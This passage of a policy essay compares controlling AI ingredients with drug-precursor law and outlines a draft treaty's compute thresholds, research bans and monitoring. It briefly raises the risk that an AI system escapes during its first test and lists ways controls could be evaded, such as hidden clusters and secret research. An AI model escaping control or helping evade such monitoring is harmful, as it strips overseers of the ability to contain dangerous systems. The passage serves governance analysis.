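The objection also doesn't apply to many dangerous systems. A model that helps criminals break into company networks harms one victim at a time, much as a drug does. An order issued after fifty attacks could prevent more, provided the developer still had the only copies of the weights.

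Officials may not know at first which kind of system they face. If a system might escape during its first test, any useful control has to come before the test and apply to what goes into building the system.

### Controlling the ingredients

The CSA already does this for drugs. It covers "listed chemicals", which manufacturers use to make controlled drugs but often have ordinary uses too. The rules for these chemicals are lighter than those for the drugs. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is a crime to possess or distribute a listed chemical while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that someone will use it to make a controlled drug illegally. The DEA also sets quotas for three of these chemicals, including pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that can be turned into methamphetamine.

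The main ingredients of an AI system are chips, the computing power spent on training, and research.

| Ingredient | What makes control possible | How control could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones | Smuggling, and chips already sold |
| Training compute | Large training runs need large data centres | Better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites |
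| Research | Few people can advance the frontier | Secret work, or AI systems that do the research |

Chips are in some ways easier to control than chemicals. Scher and colleagues report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. But chips can be reused after a training run, whereas the pseudoephedrine used to make methamphetamine is consumed in the process. Controlling chip sales is therefore not enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor how owners use their chips.

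Limits on compute weaken as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, an ability that now takes ten times the legal limit would fit within it in under seven months. This is why *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats research restrictions as necessary alongside chip controls, although it does not settle which research to restrict.

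Drug law offers little guidance on whether listing could restrict the publication of AI methods. It restricts who may handle a banned drug, but chemists can generally publish how they made one. An American ban on publishing AI methods would face the same First Amendment problems as any order against a research paper.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues combine all three controls in a November 2025 draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Like many AI laws, the draft uses training compute as a stand-in for capability.

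| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

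Sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a small hidden cluster would be slow. The technical body that runs the system could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the frontier. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure to leave room for better algorithms. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a threshold for banned training. Those thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference, which suggests that nobody knows where the danger begins.

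The research rules look more like drug scheduling. Officials would sort restricted research into two categories, Controlled and Banned, and could move the boundary between them as conditions changed. Restricted topics include better ways to train general-purpose systems, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Countries would have to monitor Controlled research and prevent Banned research, including by stopping people from funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted.

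In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the technical body would update the thresholds to keep pace with new developments. The body's head could change them immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The DEA, by contrast, must wait before issuing an emergency order. However, the United States and China would each have a veto on the council, so either could let a necessary restriction expire.

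The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption may already be out of date. Jaffe and Sherburn have since measured rapid gains in how efficiently models choose AI experiments. If current models can do much of the research themselves, banning the training of new ones will not be enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor how people use existing ones, which Scher and colleagues consider harder and more invasive.

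A halt might also become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause frontier AI while their stocks of computing power keep growing. As those stocks grow, a secret project can reach the paused frontier faster, leaving the other side less time to respond. In the paper's example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends that to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

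These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Their draft would let the Executive Council cap how many AI chips factories make each year. If Gan's reasoning is right, a halt that long would probably need such a cap from the start.
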